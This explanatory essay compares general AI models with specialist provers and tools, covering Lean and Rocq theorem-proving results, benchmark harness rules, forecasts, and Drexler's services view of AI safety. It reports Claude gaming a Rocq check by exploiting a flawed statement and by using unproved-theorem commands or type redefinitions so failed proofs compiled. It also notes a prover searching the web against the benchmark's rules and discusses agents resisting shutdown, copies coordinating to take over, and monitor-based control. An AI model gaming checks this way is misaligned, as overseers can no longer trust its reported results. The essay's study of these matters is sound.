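It is unclear how specialized AxiomProver is. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) groups it with Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 as systems that rely on "massive, domain-specific fine-tuning", but that is a competitor's description. Axiom Math calls it an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble", which could include general models. Seed-Prover 1.5 is more clearly specialized, because ByteDance trained it by having it work with Lean and related tools on a very large scale.

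Twelve problems are too few, and the budgets differ too much, to rank the top systems. But the results do show that in January 2026 a team could match the best specialists by connecting general models to Lean, without training anything.

### The same problems in Rocq

The general models may do well in Lean because they have had much the same practice as a model trained to prove theorems. Their developers don't disclose how many Lean proofs were in the training data. Testing the models in a less popular proof assistant can partly check this explanation, since they have probably seen fewer proofs written for it.

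In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) gave the 12 problems to Claude Opus 4.6 in Rocq. AI developers have focused far less on Rocq than on Lean, and a prover trained to write Lean can't simply switch to Rocq. Claude solved 10 of the 12, although one of those proofs exploited a mistake in the formal statement and had to be repaired later. Claude worked on an isolated machine with no web access, and the Lean solutions on the internet appeared after its training data ended.

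Claude was prompted to assemble a team including an expert mathematician, an expert in formal verification and a devil's advocate. One instance of Claude ran the project, started 141 others and wrote the mathematical hints they received. Claude did more of the planning here than in Numina's solution to A5. The run took about 18 hours of active work and cost an estimated $1,760, close to the roughly $1,800 Liu and colleagues budgeted for all 12 problems in Lean.

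Specialist software still mattered. In an earlier run, Claude proved 198 of 244 easier problems with only the Rocq compiler. Baudart and colleagues studied the failures and, with Claude's help, built eight tools to prevent them, including one for searching Rocq's libraries and another for inspecting unfinished proofs. But Rocq's built-in automation, which could prove 22% of the easier problems without a language model, solved none of the Putnam problems.

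This is good evidence that the general model supplied the breadth. Engineers adapted the tools to Rocq, but nobody had to retrain the model. The test isn't fully independent of Lean, because Lean and Rocq have similar foundations and the Rocq statements were partly translated from Lean. A system with much less in common with Lean would be a harder test.

### Do trained provers still lead anywhere?

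PutnamBench no longer distinguishes the top systems. Logical Intelligence announced in August (*Aleph prover*, 2026) that Aleph had solved all 672 problems, at an average cost of about $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. The company fine-tuned Aleph to prove that computer code is correct, and reports that it is also good at contest mathematics. The first complete score on this benchmark therefore came from a specialist, though one trained mainly for a different task.

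General models were improving quickly in the meantime. In June, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, could still describe them as strong at informal mathematics but weak at writing proofs in Lean, and proposed a harness to close the gap. By October, the gap had almost disappeared on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of 100 private problems at a level that Epoch AI describes as graduate or advanced undergraduate. General models get a search tool for Mathlib, can test code in Lean, and have up to 40 turns per problem. These are some of the results from October 29:

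| System | Type | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100% | $2.70 |
| AlephProver | Trained prover | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99% | $0.78 |
| Aristotle | Trained prover | 86% | Not recorded |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 26% | $0.78 |

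The conditions mostly favoured the trained provers. Aleph and Aristotle could prove separate lemmas before the main theorem, whereas the general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle searched the web on 60 problems because Vals AI could not stop it. Aleph scored 99% with a limit of $75 and 90 minutes per problem. Its owner then asked for a second run with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph proved the remaining theorem for $113.

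That theorem, from algebraic geometry, was for some time the best argument for specialist models on this benchmark. Aristotle developed about 450 lines of supporting theory to prove it. Vals AI still says in its commentary that no language model had proved it, but the three Claude models with perfect scores must have done so since.

The specialists also did worse on cost. On ProofBench, Sonnet 5.5 did the same work as Aleph for about a seventeenth of the price, though the comparison isn't exact because the Aleph figure is what Logical Intelligence billed for a service that isn't generally available. Tomašev and colleagues had expected businesses to choose specialized models because they would be cheaper to run. A small trained prover might still be the cheapest choice for a company that needs millions of easy theorems proved, but none of these tests covers that case.

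ProofBench also illustrates the second test, which swaps the general model while keeping the harness fixed. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4 Argon raised the score from 26% to 99%, with the same tools and at the same cost per problem. But some differences on the leaderboard don't reflect mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting an answer, though nearly everything it did submit was correct.

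The strongest models may also need less feedback from Lean. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 made far fewer tool calls than most other models. They tended to look up a particular lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit. On the fourth test, this is a slight sign that the tool's value is shrinking. A run without any feedback would show how much Lean still helps.

A trained prover still holds first place on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which uses much harder problems. Most are theorems already proved on paper, and many come from recent research. In October 2026, AxiomProver was first with 264 solved problems, and an entry called "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol" was second with 262. The second entry's name is misleading, because the team's notes on its recent proofs list Claude Opus 5.5 and newer GPT models. These models split each theorem into smaller parts and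 prove them in parallel, and the team's own software controls the process.

A difference of two problems means very little in an open contest where teams choose their own budgets and problems. People also contributed to the second entry. For one of its proofs, which took 5,271 Lean files to show that a particular kind of symmetry can't occur in a three-dimensional space, they prepared starting material and chose which existing code the models could use. Aristotle's rank on this leaderboard would be hard to interpret, because the organizer usually rejected any problem that Aristotle could solve with a single query.

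The lean-eval leaderboard has also changed very fast. An earlier version had ByteDance's Seed Prover in first place with 45 solved problems. The remaining lead for trained provers is therefore small, recent and possibly temporary.

The specialists' lead in formal proof mostly disappeared within a year, which supports the general-agent picture. The main uncertainty is what counts as a specialist. Logical Intelligence hasn't published a technical description of Aleph, and if Aleph or AxiomProver calls a frontier model for the hard steps, part of the specialists' scores is also due to general models.

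### Did Lean help find the new theorems?

In 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and these results often came with a Lean proof. The proof alone isn't enough to determine how much credit Lean deserves, because the finished file looks the same whether Lean's error messages guided the search or a model translated a proof it had already found in English.

Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. The formal version is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but not that Lean contributed the proof's central new construction. The same caution applies to the AI-assisted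 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Crediting Lean with the discovery would require logs of the search or a second attempt without Lean.

The order of events is clearer for the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. On that account, the checkers mainly certified the result.

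Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe a smaller discovery in much more detail. Their system settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. It has two agents, one for each stage:

1. Rethlas, which runs on GPT-5.4, looked for a proof in ordinary language. It tried examples, searched for counterexamples and divided the problem into smaller goals, while a second instance of the model checked its arguments.
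2. Archon translated the finished argument into Lean, using Lean's feedback to correct its work.

Lean had no part in the first stage. The most important tool there was a search engine for about 13.6 million mathematical statements from research papers, which found a result by the mathematician Jensen that was crucial to the proof. Under a removal test that counted proofs found in English, the search engine would therefore get credit and Lean would get none.

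But Lean did more than check the result. It requires a formal proof even of steps that a paper would justify with "clearly" or "it is well known", so Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in both the English proof and the papers it cited. If a gap had been impossible to fill, the supposed discovery would have been an error. Discovery is hard to separate from certification in such cases, since an argument with a serious gap isn't yet a proof.

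Checking a proof in Lean can also lead to changes in the mathematics. Liu and colleagues used Numina-Lean-Agent to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, working with a mathematician and a Lean expert. The project produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks. The agent sometimes detected and corrected false intermediate statements. Lean's error messages helped by exposing wrong or incomplete steps, though the main theorem came from the mathematician's paper.

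Some projects are at the other extreme and only certify known results. Ju and colleagues describe how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the best way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Mathematicians had found those proofs years earlier. AlphaProof is close to the opposite case because it searched for its proofs inside Lean.

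The 2026 research results with a clear history resemble the sphere-packing case more than AlphaProof. General models did most of the discovery in ordinary language, and their findings were then certified, and sometimes repaired, in Lean. A trained prover's skill at writing Lean is most useful in that second stage. The Putnam results fit this pattern, since adding a model that reasoned in English made a much larger difference than any specialist prover's lead.

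### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Ju and colleagues point out that once a proof compiles, people no longer need to read it, but they still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

Small conventions can change what a formal statement means. Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that every division has a value. In ordinary mathematics no real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, but in Lean *x* = 0 does. Translating the ordinary claim into Lean word for word would therefore produce a false statement, which a prover could correctly disprove.

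Longer definitions leave more room for mistakes. Mathlib has had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for years, and it takes only a few lines once the zeta function is defined. The Unique Games Conjecture is about the difficulty of computation, so its statement needs definitions of the games, approximation and efficient algorithms. Lean can't check that these definitions are the right ones, so an expert has to, though this is much faster than checking a long proof.

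The Rocq study had this problem with A3, which is about a game in which two players take turns and a player with no legal move loses. The formal version allowed a strategy to return no move, so a strategy of never moving trivially met the definition of a winning strategy. Claude used it to prove the formal version of the claim that the second player wins, within 67 minutes. Rocq was correct to accept the proof, because it was valid for the statement as formalized.

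When Baudart and colleagues asked Claude to close the loophole, it worked for about nine hours before concluding that the problem statement was wrong. The researchers then pointed it to AxiomProver's version, in which a player must produce a valid move. Claude translated that version into Rocq and proved it in about an hour. Most of the time went into recognizing the error in the statement, which the proof assistant did not help with.

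Benchmarks contain such errors too. While working through PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 problems whose Lean statements didn't match the English originals. People at Logical Intelligence checked each proposed correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. Before the corrections, a prover could have earned credit for proving a different theorem from the one intended, or failed because the Lean statement was false.

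The risk of letting a model correct false theorems is that it can also make difficult ones easier. In Baudart and colleagues' earlier run, 14 of Claude's failed proofs used Rocq's command for accepting a theorem without proof, and six more redefined a type to get around the theorem, yet all 20 compiled. The researchers now have a program apply the finished proof to the original statement, which catches both tricks but not errors in the original statement itself.

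Aleph found the 28 errors by comparing formal statements with English ones, which requires some understanding of both languages. No proof assistant can do that, and a prover trained only on Lean would not understand the English. As trained provers lose their advantage at writing proofs, the ability to make such comparisons may account for more of the difference between systems.

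## How do benchmarks, forecasts and bets count a model that uses tools?

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on what the rules allow. For a model that uses tools, the rules have to specify which tools it may use and who may set them up. Forecasters, benchmark organizers and researchers who define general intelligence have set different rules, so the same system can be eligible under some and not others.

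### Metaculus's "unified" system

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked its users for a date, and in late October 2025 their combined estimate was October 2027. To count, one AI system must do four things:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win a particular kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person
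- answer Winograd schema questions, which depend on working out what a pronoun refers to
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

The rules require a "single unified software system" that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. They exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above," so a developer cannot qualify by putting four narrow programs behind one menu.

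A language model that calls Stockfish would probably be eligible, because chess isn't one of the four tasks and Stockfish couldn't help with any of them. But a chatbot that handed Montezuma's Revenge to a program trained only on that game would break the rule, even if the program sent back a commentary for the chatbot to repeat. Passing on Stockfish's moves would also break the rule if chess were one of the tasks.

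A model with a code interpreter has a stronger claim. Python isn't specialized to any of the tasks, and the model can explain a program it wrote itself. Students could also use calculators on at least part of the SAT. It is harder to judge a model that uses Python to load a program someone else built to play Montezuma's Revenge, because that specialist program would be playing the game.

AlphaProof fails because it is too narrow. Its network, tree search and proof assistant work together on every problem, but it can't hold a conversation or play a video game. Connecting it to a chatbot wouldn't help if AlphaProof then did all the mathematics and nothing else, because the rules exclude that kind of sub-system.

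The number of parts therefore matters less than whether the system relies mainly on the same part for all four tasks. Removing parts one at a time could help test this. If removing one ruined the game score but left the other three results unchanged, that part would probably be a specialist of the excluded kind.

### The forecasts about Olympiad gold

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve, and neither required the winner to be a general model.

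Christiano later explained, in a comment quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had used the IMO Grand Challenge's definition. He wanted the outcome to depend on whether "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold." This avoided arguments about whether developers had tuned a later system to the problems.

The full rules of the Grand Challenge required a program to read problems and write proofs in Lean. AlphaProof was the kind of entrant expected under those rules. The Google and OpenAI models that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in English, so they would not have qualified. Christiano's one-sentence version does not require Lean, and both models met its terms.

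The gold medals settled the forecast in Yudkowsky's favour. He had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano did, which makes the likelihood ratio at least 2. A reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now put at least 67% on Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only about 1.1 in Christiano's favour (0.92/0.84, taking Yudkowsky's probability as 16%).

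The forecast's outcome alone doesn't directly support either the services picture or the general-agent picture, because any kind of system could have won. With one more point in 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 would arguably have settled the forecast a year earlier, although they took much longer than contestants are allowed. The evidence for the general-agent picture is the kind of system that won.

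According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the general models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI system had solved. The general models had caught up with earlier systems, but the contest was a poor test of whether they had gone further.

Christiano's other forecast tried to keep narrow tools from deciding the outcome. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, which usually meant Problem 6. Problem 3 counted instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. One worry in the discussion under his post was that many geometry problems and inequalities are hard for people but easy for machines.

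The second exception applied in 2024, when Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 counted instead. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. In 2025, Problem 6 counted, and none of the leading systems solved it. The 4% event therefore did not happen under Christiano's procedure.

Manifold, another forecasting site, dealt with hybrids more directly. Its market on the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, held the AI to the contestants' time limits but accepted problems and proofs in either formal or ordinary language. When somebody asked whether a combination of several language models would count, the reply was that many AI systems already consist of several AIs and "that still counts."

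### ARC Prize and the argument over harnesses

ARC Prize, a nonprofit organization, changed how it reports results in 2026 after a dispute about what a harness may do. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

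level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, allowed no special harnesses or added tools on the official leaderboard. Every model got the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win. The best score was 0.5%.

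The paper gives two reasons for this rule. A harness can contain the answers to particular games. To prove this, the organizers released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also contain people's strategies for games of this type, and then the score partly measures the people who wrote the harness. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a handcrafted harness. In another game, it scored 0% either way.

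People can disagree about whether a harness is specific to a benchmark. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of results from the company Symbolica, the user lairv passed on the claim by Symbolica's developers that their harness wasn't made for ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, replied that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts.

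In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised the opposite objection, that a generic harness can limit a model's performance. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

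OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, a kind of summarizing it calls compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting contains information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. For GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize reported these scores and costs:

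| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The choice of harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% reflects the better model, and each row of the table shows what the memory features added.

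Those features help with almost any long task, whereas a harness full of strategies for one game helps only with that game. Astra's gain from the adapter is therefore not evidence that a general model needs specialists.

Under its current policy, ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and lists any exception in its published settings. It doesn't allow web search because a search could leak the private games. The policy also caps each official run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000.

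Developers can submit systems with their own harnesses to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Submissions must be general purpose, and developers report most of the scores themselves. Purpose-built systems have a separate competition with strict computing limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with the Provider Adapter. The two scores come from different tests, so they don't measure how far the general model is ahead.

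### Tools in definitions of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted areas, based on a theory of human abilities, and adapts the tests psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

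The benchmark is meant to test each ability separately because a system might get through a broader task by "compensatory strategies," such as using a tool. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A harness that saved notes to a file could help it answer questions about yesterday's conversation. Under this approach, though, the file shouldn't count as the model's memory, just as an address book doesn't improve its owner's memory.

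*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the ratings. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are "Virtuoso Narrow AI," meaning they perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a narrow task. No general system had reached that level.

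Calling Stockfish doesn't lower a language model's performance-based rating, but it doesn't raise it much either, since chess is only one task among many. A code interpreter could raise a model's general rating more because it is useful for many tasks.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. Their group, also at Google DeepMind, includes Morris. They admit that a model would then seem to become more intelligent when somebody built a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events test its searching instead of its memory. At the very least, Burnell and colleagues would give the people in the comparison group the same tools as the AI.

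### Should testers remove the tools?

Removing the tools makes it easier to compare models and to find weaknesses that the tools hide. It also gives some idea of how well a model will perform when no suitable tool exists. With a simple harness, people are less likely to mistake its designers' ideas for the model's intelligence.

It is hard, though, to test a model entirely by itself. Burnell and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the parts may not be separable. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might use tools behind the company's interface without the testers knowing. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, some software also has to determine what the model sees next, and both keeping and deleting the model's earlier reasoning are design choices.

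There is also a good case for testing models with their tools. We normally assess people with the tools they use, such as an accountant with a spreadsheet. More importantly, the effects of AI in the world come from whole systems. A hospital that gives a model access to a drug database needs to know how often the two together recommend a wrong dose. Someone assessing whether an agent is dangerous needs to know what it can do with the tools it will have, and a low score without them could be falsely reassuring.

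Giving people the same tools doesn't always make the comparison fair. In one test, Astra could run code and wrote its own programs for a maze game, including one to find routes and another to predict where guards would move. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize could have given them Python, but most people can't program.

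For dividing credit, the most useful approach is to publish both results, since the difference between them is a removal test.

### What a score should state

To judge a hybrid system's score, a reader needs to know which tools it could use, who built the harness, how large the budget was, and how the system did with each part removed. Here is how that information might look for two well-known results:

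| | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 99.9% | 28 of 42 points |
| Tools | None declared | Lean, a geometry engine, and Gemini with Python |
| Who prepared the system | OpenAI designed the memory features for general use | Google DeepMind built both systems for mathematics, and experts translated problems by hand |
| Budget | $18,817 | Two to three days for each of AlphaProof's solutions |
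| With a part removed | 54.8% in the Standard harness, with the same reasoning effort | 7 points without AlphaProof, 21 without AlphaGeometry 2 |

"None declared" is more accurate than "none" when testers can't see behind a company's interface. The budget should include the number of attempts as well as time and money, since a system with a thousand tries may need much less skill than one with a single try.

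The entry for the harness should also state whether its builders had seen the test tasks, even when the builder is a model. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, play five practice games, and revise all the code twice. Results across the 27 experiments ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and scores improved more on the practice games than on games the models hadn't practised on. A model deserves credit if it can build a good harness for unfamiliar games, but only scores on new games can show that it can.

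Tests that remove parts of a system should also try removing the language model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a harness that an automated method, Meta-Harness, developed for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The harness was for ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, and contained fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something, and a table of likely locations for 47 objects. It chose every action by rule and never called the language model, so removing Qwen would not have changed the score.

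## Does a system built from parts behave like a set of services or like one agent?

Removal tests and Shapley values can show which part of a system supplied the skill, but not which part directed the others. A film director who can't act, light a scene or write music can still tell everyone else what to do. Similarly, a hybrid system can get its results from specialist tools while one general model plans everything the tools do.

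To find out who is in charge, we can ask who splits up the task, chooses the tools, keeps the memory and decides when to stop, and whether each part has a bounded task. The answers differ greatly between a fixed pipeline such as LLM+P and an open-ended coding agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe an extreme case of open-ended agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. They supplied no scientific ideas.

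| Question | LLM+P | Swarm of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task? | The designers, in advance | The agents |
| Who chooses the tools? | The designers | The agents, which may also get new ones |
| Who keeps the memory? | Nobody; each problem starts afresh | The agents, in files they write |
| Who decides to stop? | The planner halts when it has a plan or runs out of time | The people running the swarm |
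| Is each part's task bounded? | Yes | Some smaller tasks are, but the whole is not |

The same language model could work in either system, so the answers depend on both what the model can do and how people set the system up. Most everyday uses fall in between. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix one bug, the agent works out the steps and picks its tools, but its job ends when the bug is gone. That is easy to change, since coding agents now have a command that keeps them working until they reach a goal, as the mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) mentions in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

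### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

Drexler's argument that systems made of parts are safer depends mostly on the last question. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), he argued that people can use very capable AI to make AI safer without having to trust it. He explained the reasoning more fully in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (early 2026), a summary of his recent essays that he produced with Claude's help.

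He bases his proposal on how organizations run large projects. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose a plan, with advice from AI. Specialized systems would then carry out parts of it with fixed budgets and limited authority, while monitors reported problems so that people could revise the plan.

A system with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts this but thinks designers can avoid giving systems open-ended goals. A system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources. He also argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) that people wrongly expect AI to have a survival instinct. Evolution favoured animals that stayed alive, whereas developers train models to do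 tasks well.

The parts could still cooperate against the people using them. Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, training them differently and restricting their communication, so that safety doesn't depend on any one part being reliable.

This design is plausible, but no one has to adopt it. "Sell as many subscriptions as possible" is an ordinary business instruction with no natural end, and Gusev and Bernal Neira needed only a few words to tell their agents to keep going.

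### Have events borne him out?

In the 2026 essay, Drexler wrote that AI was still developing in the direction he had anticipated. He said that systems with many components had become dominant, and that most products sold as "agentic" organized work on particular tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own.

He had given an economic reason in June 2025, in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. A model with more parameters needs proportionally more training text, so the cost of training grows roughly with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion. Together, the 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters as the large one. As an example of specialists working together, he cited Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model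 draws on 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

The arithmetic is right but overstates the advantage, because each of the 10,000 models would have to learn the basics of language separately, and much of what they knew would overlap. Drexler also acknowledged that specialization had been limited so far because specialists need carefully chosen data and are difficult to coordinate. He expected AI assistance to reduce both problems.

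The same essay gives large language models a new place in the services picture by treating generality as "a specialized role", in which a large model understands the request, tracks the context and directs smaller models. But a model in that role also splits the task, chooses the tools and keeps much of the memory, so the spread of such systems supports both Drexler's expectation that AI would have many components and his opponents' expectation that something broadly capable would run them.

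Drexler also warned that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having very few abilities of its own.

### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern argued that "tool AIs" would lose out to systems that act. A tool AI only provides information, as a route planner does, and leaves people to act on it.

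Part of the argument is that companies have an economic reason to remove people from the process. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. As the software improves, people become a larger share of the delay, so a company gains more by removing them.

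Gusev and Bernal Neira have already run into this problem. Within weeks, their agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Suppose the agents' work takes 3 weeks and the review takes 12. Doubling the agents' speed would shorten the project only from 15 weeks to 13.5, whereas skipping the review would shorten it to 3.

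Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent. An algorithm that learns to act can also learn which data to study, how long to work on a question, and when to consult a database or another program. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing games itself and exploring positions that the human games didn't contain.

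Gwern added a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because the agent can always choose not to act and so can do whatever the tool does. Lin and Xu reasoned the same way when they argued that a model can always ignore its code interpreter. Both arguments need a similar qualification. Gwern noted that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The economic half of the argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record, since language models acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without choosing actions.

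Gwern's essay also uses "agency" broadly, to cover both a network that learns which part of an image to examine and a system that trades on the stock market. A system can choose its own data and tools and still stop after answering one question. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect models to take over planning and the choice of tools, but weaker reason to expect tasks without limits. Some customers will want those too, though, including trading firms, which always want more profit.

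### A small model in charge of larger ones

How much general ability does the model in charge need? In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to direct other models and tools. It could search the web, run code, call models specialized in mathematics or programming, or pass a question to a large general model such as GPT-5. The training rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed, and following the user's preferences about tools.

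At each turn, the small model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. A run ends when the surrounding software sends a stop signal or after 50 turns. The table shows results on the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The costs are averages over this test and another.

| Model in charge | What it could call | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
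| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to direct | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

Access to the other models raised Qwen's score by 26 points before it was trained to direct them. The training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Most of the system's knowledge therefore came from the models that Qwen called, while Qwen, a small model, planned the work.

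GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, because it kept handing work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. Su and colleagues treat this as a bias toward related models. So a much stronger general model coordinated worse than a small one with the right training. The small model also scored highest, at 22.0%, when the researchers swapped the models it had trained with for others. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 17.8%.

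This result favours the services picture on the third of the four tests (who fits the parts together), because a small specialist could learn to coordinate. However, GPT-5 received only instructions, and it might have done better with the same training. Single models also soon outscored the whole system. Claude Mythos Preview did so without tools, although it took the full exam, including questions with images.

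ToolOrchestra also fits part of Gwern's argument, since the small model improved by learning through trial and error which tools to use. One model made nearly all the decisions, but the system still did no more than a service would, because each task was a single question with a limit on the number of turns.

### Copies of one model

When most of the parts are copies of the same model, they may not be as separate as they look. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in a 2023 reply to Matthew Barnett's essay on the economics of general models. Barnett had credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems rather than one huge, unified system. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had doubted that AI could be copied. He said that in the stories about a single AI taking over, many copies acted together, coordinating so well that it made sense to call them one agent.

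He argued that copies of ChatGPT have the same memories from training and largely the same values. When the company updates the model, every copy changes. He thought the main reason to deny that a system is one agent is to point out possible factions and power struggles inside it, and he saw little that could divide these copies. He doubted that giving them different instructions would do so.

Barnett agreed that the copies were a significant point against Drexler's model, but replied that GPT-4 did not coordinate with other copies of itself to achieve long-term goals. It was a bounded service, as Drexler had described. Its values could also vary with its instructions, and nobody had yet watched large groups of copies work together, so it was too early to conclude that they would have no factions. He also said that generality doesn't rule out a division of labour, since a human assistant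 can do many kinds of work and the economy still divides work into jobs.

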